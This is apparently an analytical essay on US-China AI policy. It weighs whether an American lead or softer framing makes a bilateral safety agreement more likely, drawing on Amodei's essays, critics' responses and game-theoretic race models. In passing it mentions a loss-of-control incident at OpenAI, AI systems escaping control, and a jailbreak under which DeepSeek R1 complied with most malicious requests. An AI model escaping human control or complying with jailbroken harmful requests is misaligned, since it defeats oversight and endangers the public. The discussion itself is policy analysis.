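He also rejected a pause more firmly than in September, when he had only thought a global one unlikely. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. A week later he seemed a little more open to a pause. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, a short report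 that doesn't give the occasion, says he thought a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, though he doubted that such an agreement would last. He preferred to combine national regulation, chip controls, limits on distillation and faster adoption of safeguards, which he thought could slow AI in other countries too. In an optimistic scenario, this would provide one or two extra years for safety work. The chip controls and limits on distillation would slow China whether or not it agreed to anything.

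Most of Part 2 is about what should happen inside the United States. Amodei proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. The speed limit would be a waiting period during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had earlier compared Amodei to a driver who slows from 90 km/h to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day version, he changed the lower speed to 85 km/h.

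Fourteen days is much shorter than even a two-month lead, so Anthropic can make this promise without any help from China. The longer waiting period might also fit within that lead, but it wouldn't provide the year or two that Amodei wants. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the longer period to delay the main milestones by months.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) notes that Amodei says little about international coordination. He infers that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small, though he grants that Amodei never says so. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate.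 An essay about American law would naturally say little about diplomacy, so the lack of discussion is weak evidence of what Amodei thinks. But the length of the American lead supports Lifland's view that a deal would probably be needed, even on Amodei's shorter estimate of the time required.

Amodei briefly answers the objection that slowing down would give China the advantage. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He then backs three export-control bills: MATCH and AI OVERWATCH, which he had already supported in June, and the Chip Security Act.

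### What moved after May

In May Anthropic supported dialogue with Chinese AI experts without suggesting what might come of it. Four months later Amodei listed possible agreements between governments and judged the chances of each. He had also accepted that American companies should slow down, whereas in its May paper Anthropic had urged policymakers to "lock in" the American lead and speed up the adoption of AI in democracies.

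He still wanted the lead to be as large as possible and relied on the same restrictions to get it. But the May paper had presented the lead mainly as a source of influence and leverage. In September, he also described it as time that American companies could use for safety work if China never agreed to anything.

The September essay's language about China was no softer. A reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), quoted the essay's terms "authoritarian", "grave danger" and "militarily existential", and called it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after such language.

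## The case that a US lead makes agreement possible

In its 2028 paper, Anthropic claims that the United States can best engage China on safety from far ahead, but it never sets out the steps of the argument. They are scattered through the paper and through the work of other people who want a large American lead. Put together, they come to four premises:

1. A lead gives the leading country time to be careful.
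2. A close race pushes companies and governments to cut safety work.
3. A country that is behind has more to gain from a deal.
4. Access to advanced chips is something the leader can bargain with.

Extra time and less pressure would help the United States slow down on its own. An agreement also requires China's consent, so the argument that a US lead makes one possible depends on what China would gain and what the United States could offer.

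Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy and a former technology official in the Biden White House, argues for the lead mainly on military grounds. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded in September 2025, he said that AI could become transformative within three years and that "we shouldn't try to make this a close race". He said that Western export controls during the Cold War did not aim to keep the Soviet Union just two generations behind. That goal became popular after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no major enemy preparing to fight it, and he thinks China's military plans call for a return to the older policy. In December, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the biggest factor under American control that could let China catch up. His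 argument is a reason to want a very large lead, but other people make the connection to diplomacy.

### Time to be careful

Amodei argued in 2025 that a country two years ahead can spend six months on safety and still be in front. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues put the present US lead at about eight months and work out how it might grow to two years. The United States and its allies can make 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but American companies have only about ten times as much to use as Chinese companies, which also buy, smuggle and rent American chips. Tighter controls could raise that advantage to well over 100 times and add several months to the lead. Stopping distillation might add another seven months. They concede that a thief could still wipe out the lead by copying the best model's trained parameters.

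They estimate that a tenfold increase in the compute advantage is worth only several months. The blogger Scott Alexander had put it at one to two years in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The United States has had roughly a tenfold advantage, and most estimates have put its lead at less than a year.

Alexander's main contribution is to estimate how much safety rules would shrink the US lead. He calculates that the testing and reporting rules under discussion when he wrote would add about 1 percent to the cost of training a model, and the next round of rules perhaps another 1 percent. A country able to train a model ten times bigger than China's best could then train one about 9.8 times bigger. Selling China large numbers of advanced chips, by contrast, could cut the compute advantage to about twofold. He therefore argues that people who oppose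 safety rules for fear of losing to China should worry far more about chip exports. His argument works well for tests and reports, but Amodei now wants companies to wait before using a new model to build the next one. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up most of a three-month lead, however many chips the United States had.

A leader can also use its lead to go faster and try to finish first. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations recalls, in the Council's *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, what the head of a major AI lab told him two or three years earlier. The lab head said it didn't matter if the export controls leaked, because they only had to slow China for three or four years, "and we're done".

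Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, explain why a leader might think this way. In some contests, each step ahead is worth more than the one before, so a country gains more by pressing on as its lead grows. A country whose AI is 5 percent better might win an extra 5 percent of the world economy, while one whose AI is 10 percent better might win 20 percent. Anthropic seems to think AI is such a contest, since it expects a compute advantage to compound, producing better algorithms and then a durable lead. But if so, the leader will be more tempted to put off caution as its lead grows, even though a larger lead makes caution less risky.

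The leaders' record is mixed. Amodei writes in Part 2 that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Trump dismissed the slowdown plan within days. By the end of November, however, there was a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. A lead gives the US room to be cautious, but whether it uses that room depends on American politics.

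### Safety work in a close race

Anthropic argues that if Chinese labs are level or close behind, companies in both countries will release models sooner and test them less, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Its evidence on safety practice is about Chinese labs. It says that three of 13 had published safety evaluations and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites CAISI's test of DeepSeek's R1-0528, which complied with 94 percent of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models.

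An independent assessment in April 2026 also found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to those weapons far more often than American frontier models did. Many Chinese labs publish their models' weights, which lets anyone remove any safeguards they have. But Moonshot has since replaced the model tested with K3 and K3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek has replaced its own with V4.

The count of three in 13 is harder to interpret because it measures publication, and a lab may test its models without publishing the results. Other organizations also run tests. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab examined 18 models for seven kinds of frontier risk and found biological and chemical dangers in most of them. Anthropic gives no matching count for American companies, and some of what those companies publish is compulsory. Fist and colleagues note that California and New York require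 frontier companies to publish their safety frameworks.

Even if Chinese labs really are much less careful, that doesn't show that a close race was the cause. The American companies whose models refused most of the requests were also racing, both against one another and against China. The Chinese companies were behind, and if being behind makes a company skimp on safeguards, a longer American lead could make Chinese models less safe. The figures also concern misuse by people rather than loss of control, and the loss-of-control incident that alarmed Amodei began at OpenAI, in the country with the lead.

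There is better evidence that governments feel the pressure. Four days before Amodei published his plan, Bessent said, in remarks quoted by the Center for American Progress, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The United States was then some months ahead. A defender of the lead can reply that a few months are too few and that Bessent might have answered differently with a two-year lead.

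That reply assumes that people who invoke China are responding to the size of the gap. Transformer describes how the technology industry has used the story of a race with China to ask for lighter regulation, and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen calling Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety rules. Companies that find the argument useful would have little reason to drop it if the lead grew. The two state laws also passed when Chinese models were only months behind, so a close race doesn't always stop legislators.

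A lead over China also wouldn't end competition among American companies. Alex Amadori, answering Amodei's June essay, objected that everyone would still have to cut corners even if a coalition of democracies got ahead. A law that binds every American company could address this problem, and Amodei now asks for one. A lead would make such a law easier to defend.

### What a country that is behind would want

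If American companies were two years ahead, China would have good reason to want them slowed. It would face cyberattacks and weapons it had no way to match, and any accident with the most advanced systems would happen in a country it couldn't control. Mark Beall takes a similar view of the bargaining in Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, published during the May summit. Anthropic says a lead is a prerequisite for getting "favorable terms" from authoritarian states.

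Goldstein and Salib think a close race makes a truce attractive. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts at the beginning, may sensibly run. Two runners who start together would both prefer to call off the race, because either could lose. In their view, the United States and China are more like the second pair whenever their models are equally capable.

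Their example shows that the argument for a lead covers only China's reasons to sign and leaves out America's. As the American lead grows, China may want a deal more, but the United States has less to fear from not having one. The United States also gains less from a deal, since a promise of restraint from a country two years behind does little to reduce the danger from the most advanced AI.

However, the footrace analogy leaves out accidents that would hurt both countries, and a lead doesn't protect the United States from losing control of its own systems. Fist and colleagues add that the compute needed to train a given model may be falling tenfold a year or faster, so dangerous abilities will eventually spread to Chinese companies whatever the United States does. The leading country still has reason to want an agreement if it worries mostly about accidents, or about who will have these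 abilities in five years, but much less if it worries mostly about China.

A further difficulty is what political scientists call the *commitment problem*. A country that expects to grow weaker may refuse a good offer today because it doubts that the stronger side will honor it later.

Suppose that AI will bring benefits worth 100. If the two countries race, China expects to end up with 40 and the United States with 50, while the race wastes the other 10. The United States offers a deal that gives China 45 and itself 55, so both would do better than by racing. But suppose the chip controls stay in place and China falls further behind during the deal, so that two years later a race would bring it only 20. The United States could then demand new terms that gave China 25, and China would do better to accept than to race. A Chinese government that foresees this will value the original offer at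 about 25 and race now for 40. The Americans who made the offer may have been sincere, but they can't bind a later administration.

Anthropic's own statements come close to what the example assumes. In the 2028 scenario it hopes for, the American lead is still growing. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes Amodei's September forecast that his measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". A Chinese negotiator who believed him would expect China's position to weaken every year the agreement lasted.

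Two Americans who deal with this subject report that Chinese counterparts already see the end of the Cold War in roughly these terms. When Beall mentioned American and Soviet nuclear coordination at a meeting in Beijing, someone replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". Chris McGuire, who handled technology and China on Biden's National Security Council, told Mallaby that the Chinese regard arms control as something the Americans used to defeat the Soviet Union. These reports are second-hand, and people may say such things partly to bargain, but they suggest that China would not automatically trust the United States more if it were stronger.

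In the worst case, China might act before the gap became permanent. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China could move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if it thought American companies were close to human-level general AI. He writes that an overwhelming lead could look to China "like a closing window". Goldstein and Salib make the same point about whichever country is behind.

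Negotiators can reduce the commitment problem, for example by giving China some of its benefits early, in a form the United States can't take back. Inspections of American companies would also help, by letting China see whether they were keeping to the agreed limits. But detecting a breach is of limited use if China can't respond to it, and a two-year American lead would leave China with fewer ways to respond.

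### Chips as something to trade

Chips would be an obvious early benefit to offer China. Its companies want them, the United States and its allies control the supply, and chips are hard to take back after delivery. But Amodei wants the export controls to stay in place while the two governments talk. If China expects the controls to stay no matter what it signs, they give it no reason to sign.

In October, Salib and Goldstein proposed that the United States threaten to throttle China's AI. Their proposal has a similar weakness if the United States carries out the threat too soon. The November rule on remote access left less trade to throttle, so the United States would instead have to offer relief from restrictions already in force.

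The Trump administration had meanwhile shown that the United States can also give away its leverage. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that McGuire called this "a transformational moment for U.S. technology policy", and that Rush Doshi, another former National Security Council official, thought it might decide the AI race. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States got little in return and that China didn't even want the chips.

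Yet Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Both accounts could be right if the companies want chips and the government wants independence from American suppliers. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting controlled American chips "huge, really huge". It also says that mostly officials and state media in China call the controls futile, and it suspects them of trying to influence Washington. But officials would negotiate any agreement, and they may value chips less than the companies do.

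China will probably concede less for American chips over time. Chhabra says China usually buys a technology until it can make its own, and he sees almost no chance of stopping it from doing the same with chips. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* makes a related criticism of Amodei, that export controls only delay China's development of very powerful AI. If so, the United States should try to use its leverage fairly soon, because China might need American chips less by the time the US has a lead of 12 to 24 months.

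*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a middle course in which the United States would sell China chips pegged in quality to China's own, and aim for a fixed compute advantage instead of the largest possible one. The proposal is about trade, but it would also help with bargaining. American negotiators could increase or reduce the flow of chips, and a steadier gap would give China less reason to fear that its position was about to collapse. However, the United States would give up the widening lead that Anthropic wants.

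Renting out compute would be safer for the United States than selling chips. McGuire acknowledged that if Chinese companies trained their models on American clouds, the United States could in principle cut off their access, though providers can't always tell who their customers are. But China would find rented compute a poor guarantee, because the United States could also cut off access in breach of an agreement.

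Instead of chips, the United States could offer to slow down its own AI development. This fits Amodei's plan much better, and it is worth more to China if American companies are well ahead. But he would limit unilateral slowing to the size of the lead. The United States could slow down more under an agreement that slowed both countries, provided China believed the gap would not be permanent.

### Competing and cooperating at once

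McGuire argues more modestly that rivals can make useful agreements without first settling who leads. He thinks parts of a non-proliferation regime for AI could work even "while in fierce competition", and denies that the United States must give China its best technology to get one. He says no government wants a model in circulation that makes biological weapons easy to build. During the Cold War, the United States quietly cooperated with Moscow on locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code, since neither government wanted a stolen weapon to go off. NATO's 1979 decision to deploy new missiles while offering talks is another precedent for competing and negotiating at the same time.

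Mallaby supported the chip controls in 2022 but has come to doubt them, partly because they may have ruled out cooperation with China. He argues that China will not help keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states if the United States treats it as the enemy and denies it chips. Open-weight models especially worry him, because an American ban on them would achieve little while Chinese companies kept releasing good ones. He wants the two governments to restrict these models together and supply safer AI to everyone else. McGuire replied that Biden officials had considered managing AI jointly with China but rejected the idea because they thought it much riskier than an American lead and didn't expect China to cooperate in good faith. Mallaby had just come back from China, where he found academics and company heads debating how to make models follow human intentions, and he thought Washington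 underestimated them.

Fist and colleagues would immediately tighten controls on chips and chipmaking tools, while using the official dialogue planned for September to start on common guidelines for automated AI research and ways to check compliance. They point out that American and Chinese companies both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024. The chip controls were already more than a year old by then, so they had not prevented this level of cooperation. But company promises constrain a government far less than a limit on its AI development would.

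Some measures might both protect the US lead and support an agreement. Alexander notes that tags reporting a chip's location would help catch smugglers now and monitor a pause later. He also thinks visible American caution could give more room to people in China arguing for safety. Neither benefit requires a two-year US lead.

McGuire's nuclear example also shows how slowly agreement can come. He reminded Mallaby that other countries agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, but China joined only in 1992. Amodei expects the next three to five years to matter most for AI.

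## The case that the framing makes agreement harder

Some of Anthropic's critics think that denying China chips makes a safety agreement less likely, while others mainly dislike the way Amodei talks about China. Amodei could satisfy critics of his language by rewriting an essay, without reducing the American lead. Critics of the chip controls want the United States to give something up, or at least offer to.

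### The security dilemma

In a *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes to protect itself make a rival feel less safe, so the rival arms too. Both can end up in more danger even if neither wanted to attack. The dilemma is worst when a rival can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and when getting ahead brings a large advantage.

AI has both features, by Anthropic's own account. A model that finds software flaws for people who want to fix them will also find them for intruders. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners to repair their software. In its 2028 paper, Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted an automatic Gatling gun. Anthropic uses the quote to show how much the model mattered, but it also illustrates the dilemma, since the analyst saw a weapon in a model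 Anthropic had released for defence. Anthropic also expects a lead in AI to compound, and hopes that an "overwhelming AI advantage" would deter aggression. A Chinese military planner could not be sure that the United States would use such an advantage only to deter.

Bauschard's warning that a commanding American lead could look to China like a closing window is a version of this argument. He thinks democracies need enough AI capability to defend themselves and deter attack, but he complains that Amodei never says what the United States should lead in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories and hospitals. Bauschard would ask whether an advantage is offensive or defensive, whether it works outside a benchmark and whether it would survive the next model release. Answers could make the dilemma less severe. A lead of 12 to 24 months that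 keeps growing has no end point, but if the United States said that it needed, for example, cyber defences good enough to protect its power grid, China would have some idea of where American demands ended.

The dilemma is mostly about policy, but language makes it worse. Amodei warns that powerful AI could escape human control and that it could let one country dominate others militarily. China has a reason to cooperate on the first danger, but the second gives it a reason to race. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen whom Stan quotes, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". Shultz points out that Anthropic also works with the Pentagon, including during the war with Iran, which would make it harder for Chinese officials to see its lead as purely civilian.

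A defender of Anthropic can reply that a security dilemma explains a race only between states that mainly want to be safe. If the Chinese government wants to dominate AI anyway, American restraint won't persuade it to stop. Anthropic notes that China launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip investment fund years before the export controls. This shows that China already wanted its own chip industry, but not that it was racing to build the most capable AI. Much of Anthropic's other evidence about the Communist Party concerns repression at home, which doesn't establish that China would attack anyone. Anthropic's examples of Chinese hacking of foreign companies and governments are more relevant.

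Chhabra's reply is about China's capabilities. He asked on ChinaTalk where China would be if it had the chips as well as the talent and energy, and answered that "we'd be in a much tighter race today". Chip controls can make China want to race more and still leave it further behind. That is a good answer for someone who cares mainly about who is ahead, but it doesn't help much with reaching an agreement, which depends on what China's government wants.

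One could also argue that the controls, which date from 2022, have already harmed relations with China, so lifting them now would give up an advantage without restoring much trust. This is a stronger argument for keeping the old controls than for adding new ones, and the United States added a major one in November 2026.

### Ding's objections to the 2028 paper

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks Anthropic hasn't established the assumptions that make its policy look necessary. About two weeks after the 2028 paper came out, he listed seven of them in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter, ChinAI. He compared the company's confidence to religious dogma, which isn't conciliatory either, but most of his objections are about evidence.

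Ding suggests that Anthropic's forecast has slipped. In January 2025, Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper was about 2028. Ding writes that he has been hearing that human-level AI is two years away since he began working on AI governance in 2017. Anthropic's dates have changed less than he suggests, because the company expects transformative AI to have arrived *by* 2028, which could mean 2027.

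The timing matters because chip controls slow Chinese AI companies now but, Ding argues, may over a longer period push China to build its own advanced chips and reorganise its supply chains so that later controls have no effect. If AI transforms national power within two years, the United States benefits from the controls before it loses much leverage. If the transformation takes a decade or more, as Ding thinks likely, the United States could lose that leverage before the period that matters most.

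A reader commented on the article that Ding hadn't seriously considered the possibility of rapid improvement, especially through recursive self-improvement. Events since then, including the summer speed-up that Amodei described in September, support the reader's objection.

Ding's objection about *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into everyday use, doesn't depend on when the models arrive. Anthropic says a government could field a new military capability in "weeks, not years", but Ding studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread through economies slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. He adds that even OpenAI had to reorganise a team's work when three of its engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, and that for a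 time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output. Whole armies would find such changes much harder.

Anthropic's claim about weeks is much stronger for cyberattacks than for drones, which Amodei used as his example of military domination in September. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with access to Mythos Preview than in all of 2025, and an attacker could presumably adopt such a model just as fast. Drone swarms need factories, trained units and spare parts as well as a model.

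Ding also disputes the assumption that China would win on adoption if its models were about as good as American ones. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, he writes, and his research suggests that China's military and civilian industries share technology, facilities and staff less efficiently than America's do. If he is right, the United States would lose less than Anthropic implies from a safety agreement that let China stay close behind.

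Ding's last major objection is to the choice of only two futures, a commanding democratic lead or authoritarian rules. He takes AI surveillance seriously but thinks it is a big leap to conclude that repression will become entrenched around the world if Chinese companies keep pace. He compares this to the old belief that the internet would spread democracy, which also overstated what a technology would do. He doubts that there will be separate American and Chinese systems, since the American company Perplexity has offered its subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

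Anthropic presents its two scenarios as hypothetical illustrations, so it isn't ruling out others, but neither scenario combines a close race with cooperation on safety. By late 2026 Chinese models were still only months behind, yet the two governments had agreed to set up an incident hotline. A hotline is a much smaller step than a slowdown, but the agreement shows that some cooperation is possible without the lead Anthropic hopes for.

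In a footnote, Ding welcomes Anthropic's wish to engage with China on safety but says that tighter chip controls will undermine that engagement, especially if monitoring built into chips becomes a useful way to check compliance. He allows that the controls might still be worth it and asks only that their supporters acknowledge this drawback. Anthropic's paper responds to concerns that controls will speed up China's chip industry or make its AI companies more inventive. It also argues that the larger lead that controls protect would improve the prospects for engagement, but it doesn't consider whether the controls might make China less willing to cooperate.

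### A coalition that leaves China out

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Jordan Ryan (2026) of the Toda Peace Institute responds to the coalition of democracies that Amodei proposed in June. Ryan accepts Amodei's account of the dangers and his call for binding regulation, but objects to who would make the rules.

An engineered virus would infect people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition. Ryan argues that a system for governing such a risk needs verification and legitimacy. Inspectors have to see the places where the danger is, which may be in countries the coalition doesn't trust. Governments are also more likely to follow rules they helped write. He prefers the model of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which include rivals as well as friends. He also thinks democracies weaken their claim to make rules when they shut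 others out.

Ryan acknowledges that agreeing on verification is hard. Negotiators spent about a decade on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. He concludes that governments should start designing verification for AI early, and he wants the UN General Assembly to begin before the next major leap in capability. He also wants a body with broader membership than any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary.

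One objection to a universal process is that it would take too long. If AI is improving as fast as Amodei says, the process might not have settled its membership before the next major advance, whereas a few allied governments could agree on testing rules fairly soon. Amodei's September plan also includes a step for coordinating with authoritarian governments, so part of Ryan's criticism applies more to the June essay than to Amodei's current position.

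How many countries an agreement needs to include also depends on the danger. A deal between the United States and China alone could cover most of the companies likely to lose control of a frontier system. It would do less about biological weapons, since people in any country can download an open-weight model. Ryan would still object that a bilateral deal left out poorer countries, many of which have weak health systems and cyber defences. But for the immediate goal of slowing frontier development, China's absence from the coalition matters far more than theirs.

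His criticism is of policy, but more about membership than chips. The United States could keep its export controls and still invite China to help write safety standards, but Amodei would have to drop the June condition that countries first accept the coalition's political standards.

### What would China be cooperating on?

In ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute noted that each government wants to stop the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. If the United States wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier compute, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

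The Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke had suggested an answer a few days earlier in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026). In her view, a successful dialogue would show each government what the other fears about AI and what it is doing about it, so both would be less likely to use suspicion as an excuse for reckless acceleration. She wants to keep the talks separate from the economic contest so that neither side uses catastrophic risks as bargaining chips. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) goes further in separating safety from trust. It argues that the United States has a security interest in making AI safer in both countries even if it doesn't trust China, share its models or slow down.

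This kind of cooperation had begun by November, when the two governments were moving ahead with a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for incidents, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). A government can report that an AI system has escaped, or explain how it tests for dangerous abilities, without getting chips in return. Lee's question therefore has a reasonable answer as long as cooperation means exchanging information.

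The argument is harder to answer for pacing. A limit on AI development would probably restrict how much compute companies use or what they do with it, so negotiators could hardly leave compute out of the talks. Suppose American companies have 100 units of compute for AI research and Chinese companies have 10, roughly the ratio that Fist and colleagues estimate for compute overall. If both countries halve their use, they are left with 50 and 5, and China would probably resent a deal that keeps it proportionally as far behind as before. If they agree on a common ceiling of 10, the United States gives up 90 units and China gives up none, which hardly any American politician would accept.

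An agreement would have to fall somewhere in between, or compensate China in some other way. Salib and Goldstein would threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal, whereas Thorbecke wants to keep the economic contest out of the talks. Her approach seems better suited to setting up a hotline, and theirs to negotiating a slowdown. Amodei wants a slowdown but says the United States should not relax export controls, so Lee's question remains open for the more ambitious parts of his plan. Softer language wouldn't answer it, because it concerns what each side would give and get.

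### Commercial interest

Anthropic would gain from many of the restrictions it recommends, because they would weaken its Chinese competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the broader accusation that the proposals in Amodei's plan "all benefit Anthropic". Karpf believes that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the essay appeared, and Karpf remarks that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale.

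Critics make this charge about Anthropic's position on China in particular. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, also quoted by Stan, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Shultz calls distillation a commercial concern that Amodei presents as a threat to national security. Ding adds that Anthropic recently paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it had pirated half a million books, so it is in a poor position to complain about others taking its work.

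None of this makes Anthropic's arguments false. Three American security agencies, which don't sell models, also treated distillation as a serious problem. Anthropic can also point to its ban on majority-Chinese-owned customers, which Chhabra told the Senate no other frontier AI company had matched. Anthropic gives up revenue through the ban, although the ban also makes it harder for rivals to copy Claude.

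Anthropic's commercial interest may make an agreement less likely even if Amodei is entirely sincere. Chinese officials cannot know his motives, and they have an easy reason to discount his warnings about AI because the warnings come with a request to restrict Chinese companies. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing its evidence of AI misbehaviour separately from its trade recommendations. Warnings from scientists who don't work for an AI company might also carry more weight.

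Amodei relies on embedded evaluators for verification, but Karpf doubts their independence. He argues that supervisors inside banks are effective because governments require them and can impose large fines, whereas evaluators invited in by a company may hope for a job there or lack the resources to challenge it. The Chinese government would have more reason than an American critic to doubt their independence. Amodei also supports a law requiring evaluators at every frontier company, which would help answer Karpf's objection, but China would still have to trust inspectors working under American law.

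### When only the wording is at fault

The letter in The Straits Times is the clearest example of a criticism aimed only at language. Its writer, a freelance policy adviser, agrees with Amodei that working with China would buy time to make AI safe, but objects to his terms for China. The writer also cites a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, but acknowledges that it studied the public, not political leaders.

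Some of Amodei's phrasing seems to gain him nothing. He told CBS that "even the Chinese" don't want bioterrorism, and Shultz complains that the word "even" turned a point of agreement into an insult. Amodei could have said that both governments want to prevent bioterrorism without changing his policy.

Other passages are harder to soften because their aims are hostile. In January, for example, Amodei wished for AI that could weaken autocracies from within, an aim that would threaten the Communist Party however politely he put it. To reassure Chinese officials, he would have to give up the aim or say that the United States would not pursue it against a country that kept to a safety agreement.

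The best defence of the harsh language is that Amodei has an American audience as well as a Chinese one. Trump called the slowdown plan a conspiracy that helps China, so an American executive who wants the US to slow down has good reason to show that he isn't soft on China. If tough talk helps to get safety laws through Congress, it might improve the chances of an eventual agreement more than it hurts them in Beijing. But that depends on the tough talk winning votes, and Chinese officials are reading the same essays in the meantime.

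The tone of the September essay didn't prevent the two governments from agreeing on the hotline at their summit later that month, which is some evidence that diplomats can ignore what an executive writes. It is weaker evidence about a slowdown, because Chinese officials would have to accept much greater risks on the strength of American assurances. If Amodei had written more gently while asking for the same controls, the security dilemma and Lee's question would both remain. They would not arise in the same way with a government that sold China chips while boasting that it would win. Trump said the day after the essay that "whoever wins AI, wins", ABC News reported, and his administration had already approved some chip sales.

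### Pause first, and restrict China only if talks fail

The AI Futures Project shares Anthropic's fears about AI and its wish not to let China win a race, but Lifland's response to Part 2, written for the group, puts the steps in a different order. The United States would first pause development and try to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

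Amodei rejects a pause and would keep restricting China while pursuing talks. He and Lifland disagree partly because they differ on how long safety work will take. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, while Lifland doubts that researchers are that close to knowing, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI act as people intend.

The order of offers and restrictions could matter a great deal to China. If the United States imposes restrictions before making any offer, Chinese officials can reasonably see them as an attempt to hold their country back whatever it does. Making an offer first, and imposing restrictions only if China refuses, would give China a way to avoid them. An American pause would also be hard to fake, because each month of it would shrink the American lead.

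Washington can't follow this sequence from the beginning, because the chip controls have been in force for four years. It could still say which controls it would ease if China agreed to a verified slowdown and which it would add if China refused.

The pause itself is riskier, because the American lead is probably two to seven months and an agreement could take years to negotiate. China might keep talking while it caught up, and American officials would find it hard to tell stalling from ordinary slow diplomacy. The danger would be smaller if Chinese companies depend on distillation as heavily as the American agencies allege, because they would have fewer new American models to copy during a pause.

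Another defence of Anthropic's putting restrictions before negotiation is that a company, unlike a president, can't choose the sequence. It has to recommend policies without knowing whether any administration will seriously attempt a deal, and chip controls still offer some protection if none does. That is a reason to support the controls as insurance, but Anthropic could also say what China would have to do to get them eased.

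Lifland's plan depends heavily on how Chinese leaders would interpret an American pause. He hopes they would see it as a sign of seriousness, but they might decide that American companies had run into trouble and that this was the moment to overtake them.

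## What models of an AI race predict

Anthropic wants a larger American lead over China, and many of its critics want less hostility between the two countries. Mathematical models of technology races can include both the size of the lead and the level of hostility, so researchers can change one, hold the other fixed and work out how careful the competitors would be. The models' numbers are invented, so researchers can't use them to estimate the real probability of disaster, but they can check which conclusions follow from which assumptions.

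### A race between two teams

In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.6 therefore has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster.

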